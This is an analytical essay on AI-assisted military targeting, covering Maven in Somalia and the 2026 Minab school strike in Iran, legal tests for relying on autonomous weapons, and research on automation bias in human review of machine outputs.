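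The military's own records may be incomplete. In earlier wars, Israeli intelligence listened to relatives' phone calls after a strike to learn whether the target had died and who had died with him. Sources told +972 Magazine that the army dropped this check for junior suspects marked by AI to save time. If they are right, nobody recorded how many civilians died in those strikes or whether the target was killed.

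## What do American strikes in Somalia and Iran show?

Israel has not released records showing which strikes in Gaza began with Lavender, and the United States is hardly more open about its own targeting software. Outsiders have still learned something about the software's effects. Journalists have compared civilian harm in Somalia before and after the American military introduced Project Maven there, and officials involved in an internal investigation have described how American missiles came to hit a school in Minab, Iran.

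### What the Maven Smart System does

The Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, puts Project Maven's detections and other intelligence on one screen. It combines more than 150 data inputs, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging. The system can also suggest targets and help staff compare ways of hitting them, including the fuel and munitions each would need.

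The main gain is speed. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas) quotes a Pentagon official who said staff used to do this work in eight or nine systems, moving detections between them by hand. General Michael Kurilla, a former head of US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, said his command had built a system that could strike over a thousand targets every 24 hours. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gives it long-term status. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary, says Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

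Reports differ on what language models do in targeting. According to Military Times, Maven uses Anthropic's model Claude to rank targets by strategic importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. Albergotti describes a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents, and says language models cannot yet make targeting decisions. None of these accounts explains what Claude did, if anything, with the file on the Minab school.

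Even a summary can affect a decision if it omits the one sentence that casts doubt on a target. A drafted legal justification has a different weakness, because its reasoning depends on the facts in the file being correct. If a building has become a school but the file still lists it as a naval headquarters, a model can correctly write that naval headquarters are military objectives, and a lawyer might find no legal error in the draft.

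### Somalia before and after Maven

The Intercept and Airwars jointly published *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) on 18 November 2026. It compares the two years before Maven's image recognition arrived in Somalia with the two years after. The arrival date, December 2017, comes from Katrina Manson's book about the project, and the casualty figures come from Airwars' records of alleged American strikes. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the results, and the last row of the table is deaths divided by strikes.

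| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reports of civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the increase in civilian deaths. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the earlier period. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths reflect a higher number of deaths per strike, which one or two unusually deadly attacks could explain. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly 9 in 64 to 31 in 153, but a difference of that size would occur by chance about one time in four if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

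The rules also changed in March 2017, when President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. This removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians. Donald Bolduc, the general who then headed American special operations in Africa, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically". The Nation's *Death From Above* reports that the military could now attack anyone it considered a member of the insurgent group al-Shabaab, whereas previously the person also had to pose a threat to the United States. According to Shabibi's study, officers lower in the chain of command could also approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

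These changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each one without any new software. They also began about nine months before Maven arrived, so the study's "before" period includes strikes under both sets of rules. Monthly figures would help separate the two possible causes. If the number of strikes had already jumped by the summer of 2017, Maven could not have caused the increase. Al-Shabaab fighters might also have moved closer to civilians as bombing increased, which would raise civilian deaths even if American targeting stayed the same.

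The death counts are uncertain as well. The study's two minimums total 104 deaths in four years. Airwars' archived page *US Forces in Somalia* gives a range of 91 to 167 for the whole campaign since 2007. That range counts only reports that Airwars graded as fair or that American forces confirmed, so the study seems to include weaker allegations. Somaliland Current's *New data shows the U.S. military is severely undercounting civilian casualties* reports that the US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia.

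More basically, the public does not know which of the 153 strikes used Maven. The study says that the Pentagon rarely discloses this, and that establishing AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions is "nigh impossible". The military may not always know either. It said it could not tell whether AI had contributed to a February 2024 strike in Iraq that killed a student, according to Press.lv's *Проект Maven*.

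Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. His figures support that conclusion, but they are poor evidence that Maven made individual strikes more dangerous. If the software had prevented some deaths, the looser rules could have hidden the benefit. The figures do suggest that an army can adopt such software and still kill more civilians than before, because it carries out more strikes.

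In response to the study, a Palantir spokesperson called Maven's technology critical to deterrence and "the protection of civilians in the case of war". According to Bot Mutiny, the article includes no response from the Pentagon.

### A vehicle in Barisha

Maven's role is clearer in an attack outside Somalia. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. In Shabibi's account, which draws on Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

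A survivor named Barakat told the broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but nothing about the vehicle showed that the people inside were fighters. Someone had to infer that from other evidence, perhaps the vehicle's presence near the raid. Without the commander's reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether he relied too heavily on the detection. But a system that finds more vehicles also gives its users more people to assess, often with little time.

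### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces, and stood on land that had once belonged to the installation.

Reported death tolls vary. In March, Military Times cited United Nations and Iranian officials as saying that at least 168 people died, including more than 100 children under 12. Minab's general prosecutor gave a final toll of 156 in early April. His breakdown, reported in DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026), was 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Bloomberg put the toll at more than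 150, including at least 123 children. That November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which relays an article in The Atlantic, still gave a higher figure of more than 170.

The prosecutor's figure is the most detailed, though he is an official of the country under attack. CNN attributed a figure of at least 168 children killed to Iranian state media, but that number appears to be the total death toll.

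### How the school stayed on the target list

American databases had listed the site as an IRGC facility for years. Commercial satellite images show that by about 2017 new walls and entrances separated the school from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school had a website and was active on social media, and Albergotti notes that it appeared even in Iranian business listings.

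At least one American analyst noticed that the site had changed. In 2019 the analyst noted the changes in a digital tool that was not connected to the main target database. The Los Angeles Times does not report whether the notes identified the building as a school. According to The Decoder, staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the main record. The main database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

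The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times report that targeting staff used satellite imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. But judging by the commercial images, a picture taken in 2019 should already have shown the new walls and the football pitch. Perhaps the military's imagery was older or less clear than the report suggests. Or perhaps nobody checked it for signs of a school, in which case newer pictures alone might not have prevented the mistake.

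American procedure also includes an optional step, target vetting, to check that the intelligence about a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip this step for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it vetted them. Albergotti describes another possible check, in which reviewers who noticed something odd could ask for image-analysis software to compare satellite pictures for changes. His sources did not know whether anyone had requested this for Minab.

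Staff who specialise in reducing civilian harm did not review the site either. Their reviews had become routine in recent years but were not mandatory, and Centcom had cut its team from ten people to one. Officials told Bloomberg that planners had also decided not to involve the team. The team's work includes mapping the civilian surroundings of a target, so it might have noticed the school, but even officials who criticised its absence could not say that it would have.

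### What investigators have found

The Pentagon opened its investigation in March and had not published the report by late November. Most of what is known about it comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg. They described smaller mistakes that accumulated, including outdated intelligence, a compressed schedule, cuts in civilian protection and too much reliance on AI. Their accounts are valuable because the officials were directly involved in the investigation, but readers cannot check them against the evidence.

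In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials intended to delay the report's release until after the American elections. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing and there were no updates to announce. On 22 November, nearly three weeks after the elections, 72news.ru reported that the Pentagon had still not given a cause for the strike.

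A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that the United States had not taken every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target, and that this failure went beyond negligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was indiscriminate and a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would require, and the report is not binding. The Pentagon declined to comment. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, a White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council had accomplished nothing for human rights and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

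The mission's finding on verification seems well supported by the public evidence. Checking a website or a recent satellite image of a fixed building would have put no troops in danger. It is harder to judge whether the failure went beyond negligence, because that depends on what the people who approved the target knew.

### Were people to blame, or the software?

Three weeks after the strike, Albergotti reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans, not AI. Analysts had missed the changes at the site, or had failed to record them where targeting staff would see them. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than people can. Ihor Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone company director, also doubted that AI was the main problem, though he had no inside knowledge of the strike.

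This account is probably right about where the error began. No published evidence suggests that an algorithm mistook children for sailors or invented the coordinates. But the account doesn't explain why nobody corrected the error in the days before the attack. The officials who later spoke to Bloomberg addressed this, saying that some Centcom personnel had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it was unclear why they expected that.

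Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. It also said that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the data. They added that military users often come to expect something different from what a contract provides.

If that is what happened, the software may have worked as its makers intended and still contributed to the disaster. Staff who believed that Maven checked the age of its records could have taken the lack of a warning as evidence that a record was current. That would be an error of omission, and investigators who asked only whether the algorithm made a mistake would miss it.

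Speed may have made this misunderstanding more dangerous. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials said the order for an overwhelming assault had left less time to finalise the targets, and that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. The time saved could in principle have been spent checking the intelligence, but the officials said the pressure to finish quickly contributed to the error.

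The need for speed was a weak excuse for not checking a building. If a person needed half an hour to compare old and recent images of a site and search for its name online, checking 1,000 sites would take 500 hours, or about one working week for 13 people. Centcom had compiled its list of such sites over decades, so staff could have started long before anyone ordered the attack. Unlike a mobile missile launcher, a school would not move before they finished. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Project Maven's first director, said there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had withered as a career field over two decades, so a shortage of skilled people might have been a bigger obstacle than a shortage of time.

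Defence secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal decisions. Even if that was true of the Minab strike, a person can make the final decision by accepting a record that nobody has checked. A more useful question, which Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, raised with CNN, is whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system that used it.

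### When every check uses the same record

An officer who reads "IRGC facility" in a database and approves a strike is relying on that entry just as another officer might rely on an algorithm's score. An old entry does not become more accurate when more people read it, though a database can seem safer because people wrote the entries. If Centcom had replaced Maven with a hundred extra staff who consulted only MIDB, they would probably have approved the strike on the school too.

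Suppose a hypothetical list contains 1,000 sites, five of which have become civilian since anyone last updated their records. An analyst, a targeting specialist, a lawyer and a commander each review the list using only those records, and a program then checks that each file is complete. All five sites could pass every review because their files look as complete as the rest. One person who compared each site with a recent image and caught four of the five changes would leave only one wrong target. She would do better than the others because the images give her evidence they lack.

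After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. Their protection depends on which data they search. A program that searches only the target database might find contradictory entries, but it could not detect a record that was consistently out of date. Some targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. This would add outside information, although a public map can also be wrong, and an enemy could falsify it. The 2019 remarks about Minab were also outside the main database, and a program could have found them only if it had been connected to the tool where the analyst left them.

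## Which tests of adequate reliance have been proposed, and do they hold?

Gary Corn asks about Minab whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI that used it. He assumes that reasonableness is the right standard, which is called the reasonable-attacker test here. The ICRC wants a stricter rule for autonomous weapons (the categorical test), under which nobody could rely on one to pick out human targets, however well it performed. Some legal scholars would allow people to rely on a machine once it makes fewer mistakes than the humans it replaces (the comparative test).

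### The categorical test

The argument for the categorical test has four premises:

1. An attacker must spare civilians, as well as fighters who are surrendering or too badly wounded to defend themselves.
2. Whether a person belongs to one of these groups depends on context, and can change within seconds.
3. A weapon that strikes whatever matches a general profile cannot take enough of that context into account.
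4. Its user cannot make up for this, because he does not know whom it will strike or when.

If all four are true, nobody can adequately rely on such a weapon to pick out people.

The ICRC supports the second and third premises by noting that there is no single agreed way to surrender. France and Belgium treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. A soldier who is putting down his rifle and raising his hands may look to a sensor like one who is about to shoulder it and fire. A wounded man may gesture incoherently because of pain. The ICRC adds that large numbers of weapons unable to recognise such people could leave no survivors, which might violate the ban on fighting on that basis.

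Human Rights Watch gave a different reason in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, quotes its claim that soldiers need emotions to understand other people's emotions and so judge their intentions. In its example, a frightened mother runs after two children playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier could recognise her fear and the children's game, but a machine might detect only two armed people and a third running towards it.

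The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes treaty language for the ban. It would prohibit states from developing or using autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people in any other way. A second provision would limit all other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. The draft text before the negotiators contained neither provision, although earlier versions had included the second.

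The limit on objects follows from the same worry about context. A weapon that recognises a type of enemy submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship, but one that recognises utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over could easily strike the same kind of truck carrying families away from the fighting.

The ICRC's legal conclusion is that it is "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using these weapons against people would not pose a significant risk of violations, which is a little weaker than "never". It also presents the two provisions as additions to existing law. The categorical test is therefore better read as a proposal for a new rule than as a description of what existing law requires in every case.

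### The reasonable-attacker test

No treaty sets out a reasonable-attacker test for machines, but one can derive it from the way the law already judges commanders:

1. The law judges an attacker on the information reasonably available when he made the decision.
2. A machine's output is part of that information, and so is the machine's record of errors in similar conditions.
3. Given both, a reasonable commander would act on some outputs, and check or reject others.

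Reliance is therefore adequate if a reasonable commander who knew how the system had performed in tests under these conditions, and who had made the feasible checks, would have acted on its output.

Lawyers call the first premise the Rendulic rule, after a German general whom an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried for devastating northern Norway in 1944. The judges acquitted him of that charge because he had honestly concluded, from what he knew at the time, that the military situation required the destruction.

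Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that the rule of distinction governs attacks, not weapons. A bomb cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, and the law does not require it to, because that duty belongs to the person who drops it. Likewise, the user of an autonomous weapon must know its strengths and weaknesses, and whether it is likely to strike anyone the law protects where it will be used. For example, some anti-tank weapons recognise their targets by sound or ground vibrations, and may mistake farm or construction machinery for tanks. A commander might reasonably use one on an abandoned stretch of the front, but not among fields at harvest time.

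The legal standard also depends on what the attacker can find out. In Wood's example, an infantryman clearing a trench can hear screams and see that a man has lost his weapon, so he must recognise more of the wounded than a pilot flying fast overhead.

This reasoning could reward an army for knowing little. However, the ICRC holds that activating an autonomous weapon without knowing which objects could trigger a strike is an indiscriminate attack, and a defender of the test can accept that limit. A commander who has not asked what else matches the weapon's target profile therefore cannot use that ignorance as a defence.

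### The comparative test

The comparative test starts from the purpose of the rules:

1. The rules exist to protect people from wrongful attack.
2. Human soldiers often break them by mistake.
3. If a machine would break them less often, insisting on a human means accepting more wrongful deaths.

Under one proposed test, people may rely on a machine once it complies with the law at least as well as the humans it would replace. Heller defends this test and finds that even prominent critics of autonomous weapons accept it. One of them, the former UN special rapporteur Christof Heyns, wrote that there might be a duty to use robots if they could be made to comply better than humans.

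Much of Heller's case concerns human weakness. He cites a 1993 experiment in which officers trained in anti-air warfare ignored base rates and gave more weight to evidence that fitted their conclusions. Experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees.

Heller also argues that the law requires less insight into other minds than critics suppose, and not only when soldiers surrender. In the example of the mother and her children, the first question is whether the guns are real, which is a matter of recognising objects. He concedes that if the toys look exactly like rifles and the mother shouts nothing informative, a human would be better than a machine at recognising that the children are playing.

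This is a good answer to Human Rights Watch, since a weapon does not need emotions to detect raised hands, but a weaker one to the ICRC, whose point is that gestures can be ambiguous. Engineers could program the weapon to hold fire when it detects a white flag, whether the flag means surrender or a request to talk. The man incoherent from pain is a harder case because he may make no recognisable signal.

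The evidence that machines already meet the comparative standard is thin. Heller mentions a Chinese system that sorted photographs of consumer goods, including clothes, with 94.78% accuracy, but that task is very different from recognising a muddy uniform through smoke. Trabucco and Heller claim only that there is reason to believe machines will eventually do better than soldiers in at least some combat situations, and they call their analysis impressionistic.

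Wood is more confident about present machines. He has moved away from the doubts he once shared with Steven Umbrello, and now thinks that machines can reliably recognise acts such as raising one's hands, and that some weapons already do. As support, he cites sources that report claims about South Korean sentry guns. His main example compares an autonomous drone with a bomb, so it is not evidence that a machine makes fewer mistakes than a soldier.

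### Three targets

The tests give different results for a transmitting radar, a vehicle in an empty desert, and a man whom software has flagged based on phone data.

| | Emitting radar | Vehicle in an empty desert | Man marked from phone data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical | Allowed if no civilians are present | Allowed for a tank, forbidden for a pickup truck | Forbidden if the weapon strikes on its own, no answer if a human decides |
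| Reasonable-attacker | Adequate if nothing civilian nearby sends a similar signal | Depends on the evidence that the desert is empty | Inadequate on the mark alone |
| Comparative | Probably adequate | Depends on whom the machine replaces | Unknown |

The tests give the most similar results for the radar, which is military by nature and emits a signal that is good evidence of what it is. A commander still needs to know the area because, as Wood notes, an anti-radiation missile may home in on a civilian radar station. Comparing the weapon with a human is easy, since nobody can sense radio waves unaided and the operator it replaced would be reading a similar instrument.

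Suppose the vehicle in the desert is a pickup truck of a kind the enemy often uses. Under the ICRC's proposal, an autonomous weapon could not target it, even a hundred miles from the nearest village, because pickups are not military by nature. A reasonable commander would want to know who drives there. If drones had followed 60 vehicles across the area in the past two months and traced them all to enemy camps, that would be good evidence that traffic there is the enemy's. But those sightings would still be consistent with up to about 5% of the traffic being civilian, and that share could rise overnight if fighting elsewhere sent refugees along the same track.

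Whether a weapon passes the comparative test depends on the alternative. Suppose a weapon would wrongly strike four vehicles in a hundred. It would pass if the alternative were a fighter pilot who would wrongly strike five, but fail if the alternative were a drone operator who could watch each vehicle for ten minutes and would wrongly strike only one.

The case of the man marked from phone data shows a gap in the categorical test, because the ICRC's position paper expressly excludes decision-support systems. The proposed ban would stop an army from building the phone profile into a weapon that struck by itself, but not from using the same profile to put a name on an officer's screen. This difference matters little if the officer approves every name in a few seconds. Supporters of the ban could extend their reasoning to such cases, but they would then need a way to tell whether an officer's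 approval was a real decision.

The reasonable-attacker test does apply to the officer. In the invented district, a mark alone meant about a 27% chance that the man was a fighter, and no reasonable commander would bomb a house on that basis. Even if the chance were 90%, it would be unreasonable for the officer to strike without making a check he had time for. Wood is similarly cautious about conflicts in which fighters wear no uniform. The law often requires an attacker who is unsure about someone's status to wait until that person does something hostile, although known members of an armed group who have a lasting combat role may be attacked at any time.

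Nobody can yet apply the comparative test to this man. The test requires knowing how often analysts working without the program wrongly mark people, and the only record of who was a fighter may be those analysts' own files.

### Would a ban cost civilian lives?

The main objection to the categorical test is that it may forbid the least harmful weapon. Wood imagines an enemy command centre in a city with five to ten civilians inside, including cleaners and secretaries. The attacker has a guided bomb that would kill everyone in the building and could damage the offices next door. The attacker also has a small autonomous drone that recognises uniforms well and weapons less well. The drone would kill the soldiers, but it would probably also kill three to five civilians because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol.

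Wood assumes that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate, so attacking with either the drone or the bomb passes that test. But the attacker must also minimise civilian harm, and Wood concludes that the law requires him to use the drone unless it is needed elsewhere. The ICRC's ban would rule out the drone and leave him with the bomb.

One might object that the bomb kills the cleaner incidentally, whereas the drone singles her out. Wood answers that a machine does not act, so the only attack is the commander's, and its target is the command centre in both cases. But if the commander sent in soldiers with orders to shoot anyone holding something long and thin, he could hardly describe the cleaner's death as incidental damage from an attack on a building. The drone's target profile is much the same kind of instruction. On the ICRC's view, each selection of a person by an autonomous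 weapon is a separate attack, so the drone attacks the cleaner.

A better defence of the ban is that the attacker might have a third option, which the ban would allow. A drone with the same camera could send each image to an operator, who would probably recognise a mop. The ban would lead to deaths only where no such option worked, for example because thick walls or jamming cut the radio link.

Supporters can also argue that a simple rule will save more people overall, even if more people die in some cases. If the rule allowed the drone whenever it would spare civilians, commanders would have to judge whether it would do so under pressure, perhaps from a manufacturer's figures. States first tried to restrict anti-personnel mines, and many later banned them after seeing what they did to civilians. The ICRC also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire autonomous weapons designed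 for use against people. These are reasonable grounds for a treaty, though they rest on a forecast about how armies and others would behave. They do not show that a commander who used the drone in Wood's example would have relied on it inadequately.

### Can common practice lower the standard?

The reasonable-attacker test has a different weakness, because people often judge what is reasonable by what others do. Suppose an officer in the first year of a war bombs a house only because a program marked it. He looks careless, since his colleagues would have sent up a drone first. Five years later, his colleagues rely on the program's marks too, the drone unit has closed, and younger officers have never checked a mark by hand. The same decision now looks normal, although the program is no more accurate. Less information is also "reasonably available", because the army stopped paying people to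 collect it.

The best reply is that a commander can do what most commanders do and still be unreasonable. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American shipping case from 1932, tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still found the tugs unseaworthy, because a whole trade can be too slow to take an obvious precaution. By the same reasoning, an army could not defend a bad check by saying that every other army had abandoned better ones. The duty to do everything feasible also gives the test a basis other than custom, as does tying the test to the system's measured performance.

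The reply works less well for war than for shipping. The owners of the lost barges could sue, but independent courts seldom examine targeting decisions, and armies usually keep their test results secret. If commanders are judged mainly by other commanders with the same habits, the standard may well fall in practice, even if the law does not permit it.

The standard can also rise as technology spreads. If a program reliably detected civilians in buildings and took a minute to run, a commander who did not use it would have neglected a feasible precaution.

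### Missing data and uneven errors

The first objection to the comparative test is that nobody has systematically compared machines with soldiers, as Trabucco and Heller themselves acknowledge. Heller proposes "meaningful human certification", in which people would choose a lawful target or class of targets before an operation and confirm that the weapon could perform at least as well as soldiers. They would be rested and out of danger, so Heller expects them to judge better than someone supervising the weapon in battle. But they could not confirm the weapon's ability without that systematic comparison.

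The ICRC points out that a state must determine whether its weapons can be used lawfully, and an attacker has to verify each target. An army that wants to replace a human check therefore needs evidence that the replacement works, even if nobody has shown that humans do better. It can get this evidence for targets such as tanks and radars by testing crews and machines on the same range, so the comparative test is usable for many objects long before it is usable for people.

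The second objection is that the test counts mistakes without regard to who suffers them, and better data would not answer it. Suppose that soldiers in a city of 100,000 civilians would wrongly attack 100 of them, with the risk spread evenly at one in 1,000 per person. A machine would wrongly attack only 60, but 50 of those would be among the city's 2,000 taxi drivers, whose movements resemble those of couriers. Using the machine would reduce the total by 40% but raise each driver's risk 25-fold, to one in 40.

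Human errors also fall more heavily on some groups, such as young men at checkpoints. Engineers may also be able to correct a flaw in every copy of a program at once, which an army can't do with its soldiers' prejudices. The test can address uneven errors by requiring that no identifiable group face a much higher risk than before. Someone would then have to break down the errors by group, including groups such as taxi drivers, before the first strike, because a later correction would come too late for some of them.

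### When does relying on a wrong output excuse?

Suppose the officer from the opening case approves the strike and the man turns out to be a baker. Whether the officer committed a crime and whether he relied adequately on the program are separate questions.

The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians who are taking no direct part in hostilities. A mistake of fact excuses the accused if it means he lacked the required state of mind. Heller concludes that an honest mistake excuses the accused even if it was grossly negligent. In his examples, a soldier who attacks a Red Cross ambulance believing it is a tank has not committed a war crime, nor has a drone operator who attacks mourners at a funeral believing they are Taliban fighters.

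On this view, the officer's mistake must be honest but need not be reasonable. Reasonableness still matters to the verification duty, and he may also face punishment for negligence under national military law.

An honest mistake, however, requires a real belief. An officer who thinks the man is probably a fighter, and does not care about the chance that he isn't, knows he may be attacking a civilian. Heller accepts that recklessness is sometimes enough for a war crime under customary law. In the trial of General Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that wilfully attacking civilians includes doing so recklessly, but not merely negligently. This is partly why it matters whether the failure at Minab went beyond negligence, as the United Nations mission found it did.

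Lists of targets make the mental element harder to apply. If one in ten people marked as fighters is a civilian, an officer who approves a single strike takes a 10% risk of attacking a civilian. If he approves 50 strikes, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one target is a civilian is 99.5%. Heller counts awareness that a crime is virtually certain as knowledge, so a prosecutor could argue that the officer knew he would attack civilians, even though he did not know which targets they were. The officer could answer that he believed each individual target was a fighter, and that some mistakes are virtually certain in any long war. It is unclear which argument a court would accept. The officer's position would be much weaker if he could have checked the names and chose not to.

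Someone other than the person who activates a weapon may also be responsible. In another of Heller's examples, an autonomous weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it did not know about this flaw, but the programmer did. Heller says a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. This fits poorly with his view that there is no crime if nobody had the required state of mind, because an accomplice normally needs a crime to assist. A prosecutor might do better to argue that the programmer committed the crime through the officer, which the Rome Statute allows even if the officer is innocent. Either way, the prosecutor would have to prove what the programmer knew and intended.

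If nobody had a guilty state of mind, the commander escapes liability too, since command responsibility depends on a subordinate's crime. Human Rights Watch calls such cases accountability gaps and treats them as a reason for a ban. Heller replies that the same gap exists when a soldier makes an honest mistake, so what matters is whether machines would produce more of these cases. He adds that an operator who kept using a weapon he knew had behaved unpredictably could hardly plead ignorance. The reply is fair as far as criminal law goes, but an army that used a program to approve thousands of strikes could make many more honest mistakes than its soldiers would have made alone.

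A state can be responsible for a violation even if no one is convicted. Under Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation for violations. Customary law has a similar rule. A state cannot avoid this responsibility by blaming the software or the company that supplied it.

A state is responsible for a strike only if it broke a rule. Lawyers disagree about whether a state violates the rule of distinction when its forces do everything feasible but hit a civilian through a reasonable mistake. If they skipped a feasible check, the state has breached the duty to verify, even if each person acted honestly. The knowledge needed to prevent a strike may be spread across an army, as it may have been before Minab. Each officer might truthfully say that he did not know, but the state decides how its forces record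 and share information.

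## What makes a human check effective?

Witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI informs. Critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026). An officer can approve a target without catching any mistakes. Whether he catches them depends on what he can see, how long he has and what happens to him if he refuses. Much of the evidence on this comes from medicine and aviation, where researchers can usually find out whether the person or the machine was right.

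### A second source and time to use it

A reviewer who sees only the program's evidence will tend to repeat its mistakes, so she needs information from another source, and she has to use it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), some students in a flight simulation followed an automated aid's wrong advice even though other instruments, which were always accurate, contradicted it.

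A force could make the second source harder to ignore by having an analyst study the drone video and write down what she thinks the man is doing before she sees the program's assessment. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this arrangement and two others, in which people had to wait for the advice or ask for it. Taken together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, compared with showing people the advice and an explanation straight away. The participants were choosing ingredients for meals, so the result may not carry over to targeting. They also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, which is a reason not to choose a targeting display based on its users' preferences.

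Separate evidence helps less if the reviewer shares the assumptions of the program's developers. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), the legal researcher Anna Rosalie Greipl gives the example of software that looks for threats in the way people walk. It may mark a disabled civilian as a threat if their gait was missing from the training data. An analyst who also finds the gait suspicious could watch a second video and still confirm the assessment.

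Time matters because looking for contrary evidence takes longer than agreeing. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Deciding Fast and Slow* that people followed a program's suggestions less closely when they had more time to decide. Their participants were predicting students' results, so the study does not show how many minutes a targeting decision needs. A force would have to find that out by timing its own analysts on cases with known answers.

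A military that knows how long a proper check takes can work out how many people it needs. If a check takes an hour and the software produces 100 targets a day, the rate that Israel's former chief of staff claimed for Gaza, it needs 13 people working eight-hour shifts. Four people would have less than 20 minutes for each check, whatever the written procedure required. Greipl thinks time limits and similar restrictions may reduce the risk but are unlikely to be enough, because developers' assumptions affect the output before anyone reviews it.

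### Knowing when the machine is likely to be wrong

A user who knows how often a system errs can decide how much weight to give it. *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) reports an experiment in which 24 people identified soldiers in a simulation with an imperfect automated aid. Half of them knew how reliable the aid was, and their willingness to shoot matched its actual reliability more closely than the others' did. The sample was small, and the researchers knew the error rate because they had set it. A force operating in a new country would first have to measure the system's error rate there.

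An average error rate is also a poor guide to how reliable a particular output is. If a program is wrong in 2% of cases on clear days and 30% in snow, its yearly average could be 5%. Users who relied on that average would trust the program too little on clear days and too much in snow.

Warnings can correct for this. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested 30 instructor pilots with an aid for dealing with ice on an aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw a continually updated measure of its confidence. The second group stalled less often and was more willing to reverse a response that was not working.

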